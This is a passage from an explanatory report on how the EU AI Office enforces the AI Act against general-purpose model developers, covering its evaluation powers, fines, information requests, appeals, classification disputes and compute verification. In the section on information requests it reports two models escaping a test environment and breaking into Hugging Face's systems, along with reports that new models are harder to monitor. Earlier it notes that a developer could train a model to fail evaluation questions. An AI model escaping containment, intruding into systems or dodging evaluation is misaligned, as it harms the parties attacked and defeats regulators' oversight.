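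A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these developers can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to act or explaining why it will not.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In its guidance for companies, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". If they are not enough, it can:

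1. request information and documents
2. request access to a model and evaluate it
3. require the developer to reduce a risk
4. have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled
5. fine the developer

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The power over logging matters for capability-based classification because a developer that saw the test questions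 could train the next version to fail or refuse them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but must show that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the rules.

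The AI Office has further powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches and name the companies.

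The same company can face different maximum fines for a model and a system. Under the amendment, a small mid-cap company's maximum fine for a breach concerning a system is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage, but the rule for models has no such concession. If Model A's developer were a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, it could be fined up to €3 million over its assistant and up to €15 million over the model. The model rules are therefore not necessarily milder for a company unsure which set of duties applies.

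South Korea's penalties are much lower. Eichen puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry can still order corrections during the current grace period on fines. A correction order will usually matter more to a large company than the fine, because the company may have to change or suspend a product.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects developers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they present systemic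 risk. Mätzler's firm represents developers of such models, so he has seen the process from their side.

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered informal questions.

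Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission did not send the safety questions to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them. The lack of a request therefore does not indicate that the Commission considers a company's classification correct.

Sources differ on what happens to a company that does not reply. Euractiv reports that the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company if it does not answer that either. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing one request is enough for a fine. Both can be true if the Commission can already fine the company after the first request but chooses to send a reminder first.

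The requests followed a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

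These questions are mostly about how companies carry out their duties, not whether they chose the right class, which is understandable because nobody doubts that the leading models belong in the stricter class. The harder cases are models just below the compute threshold and capable models trained with unusually little compute. The Commission can designate such models on capability alone, but it does not appear to have done so. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the rules, the supervisors and the new reporting channels, but mentions no model designated that way. A claim that the Commission has designated a model deserves little trust unless the model appears on the Commission's list of models with systemic risk or in a published decision.

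The AI Office may not have enough people to look for such models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, about one for each company that received a request in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. The July amendment requires that the AI Office get adequate resources, subject to the normal EU budget procedure, which leaves the actual number to later negotiations.

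### Asking for a reassessment or going to court

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new facts. A developer that only disagrees with the original decision has to go to court.

A developer normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision. Suing does not suspend the decision, so the developer must keep complying unless the court grants interim relief. Model A's developer could therefore have to assess systemic risks for years while it argues that there are none. If a national authority makes the decision, as it would for most hiring tools, the company challenges it in that country's courts, which can refer questions about the Act to the Court of Justice.

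Before the Commission fines a model's developer, it sends preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The developer then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, but may not share it with their client. Three weeks is a short time to dispute findings about a model's capability. If the findings rest on benchmark results, the developer may want to repeat the tests, so it should keep the tested version of the model and its own results ready.

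The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer with a weak case risks a larger one by appealing.

People affected by a system cannot ask for a reassessment, but they can use the AI Office's new complaint tool to report a developer whose system the office supervises. A separate tool lets staff and others who work with a developer report violations confidentially. These tools could be the most likely way for an authority to learn that a system is used for hiring when that use never appeared in the developer's file.

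### How often the class is unclear

Checking a classification assumes that a careful reader of the rules would reach a definite answer. The best-known figures on this come from 2023, when appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 AI systems from companies under the draft Act. It considered 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not settle the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

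The study used a draft that lacked much of the final Article 6, so the share of systems with an unclear classification may be quite different now. The exceptions remove some systems from the high-risk class but add boundaries to argue about. The study also measured the classifiers' doubts but did not test whether separate people reach the same answer. There seems to be no published test in which several people independently classify the same systems under the final Act.

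A company with many systems can run such a test itself. Suppose two reviewers each classify 50 systems without consulting each other, and each finds 10 that are high-risk. They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. This sounds good, but most of the systems are obviously harmless, and two people who each picked 10 systems at random would agree on 68% on average. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

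**(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, both reviewers labeled 5 systems "high-risk", while another 10 got that label from only one reviewer. A lawyer should read those 10 files first, and the company could not have identified them with a single reviewer.

### Common errors in the file

Some mistakes have nothing to do with unclear law, and a reviewer can find them by comparing documents that the company already has.

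| Error | How it shows in the file | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a disclaimer as an exclusion | The assessment cites only a clause in the terms of service | The clause with the advertising, instructions and technical documents |
| Confusing the model with the system | There is one class for "the product", or training compute is the reason why an assistant is not high-risk | The entry for the model with a separate entry for each system |
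| Leaving out later training | The compute figure is exactly 6 × parameters × tokens | The figure with records of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data |
| Not reassessing after a new feature | The assessment is older than the latest release notes | Each new feature with the list of intended uses |

Later training can decide the class of a model smaller than Model A. Suppose the same developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. If fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 7%, the total is about 1.03 × 10²⁵, and the developer has to notify the Commission. A file that records only the first figure would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

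New features are easy to miss because the people who add them seldom think of them as a change of purpose. A developer might describe its assistant in the assessment as one that "drafts and summarises documents". Six months later the assistant accepts 40 files at once and sorts them by how well they match a description. In the release notes, the developer calls this "smart comparison" and doesn't mention hiring, but the example on a help page is a set of CVs. The developer should have reopened the assessment before the release, and would have had to if every feature needed a dated entry in the file before it shipped.

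Companies that sell in several countries can also go wrong by copying a system's class from one country's file to another. Eichen warns that some systems in the EU's high-risk class may not be high-impact in South Korea, and vice versa. A CV-screening tool with thorough human review, for example, could well be high-risk in the EU but not high-impact in South Korea.

### Should someone verify what developers declare?

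In November 2026, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by Members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Pour Demain also wrote the staffing recommendation, so the two calls are not independent.

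Verification matters most when a small misstatement would change a model's class. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵ avoids every systemic-risk duty. A developer below the threshold also has no reason to notify the Commission, so nobody outside the company may ever look at the calculation.

The objections concern resources and confidentiality. A full evaluation takes specialists, computing power and time, and the AI Office has few specialists. Access to weights is also dangerous because every additional copy or connection gives thieves another target. The implementing regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols and keep secrets, but proving that someone broke a rule does not undo a leak. Suitable experts are also scarce, since the people who know how to test advanced models often work for the companies that build them.

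These objections are good reasons not to evaluate every model, but they are much weaker reasons not to check compute, which an inspector can do without the weights. Training Model A took about 520,000 chip-days. At the same speed, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 260,000. If the developer declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its cloud invoices or data centre records would show twice as much chip time as that figure could explain. Some of the extra time might have gone to failed runs or other models, so the records would not prove the declaration false, but the inspector could ask the developer to account for the difference.

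The AI Office could check the compute records of every developer that reports a total within, say, a factor of three of the threshold, plus a few others chosen at random. It could reserve evaluations with access to the weights for models whose records are inconsistent or whose public results look too good for their declared compute. These checks would still miss a developer that hides an entire training run or a hiring tool whose stated purpose is misleading. To detect a misleading purpose, the authority has to read the tool's advertisements and try the product, which costs very little and reveals no trade secrets.
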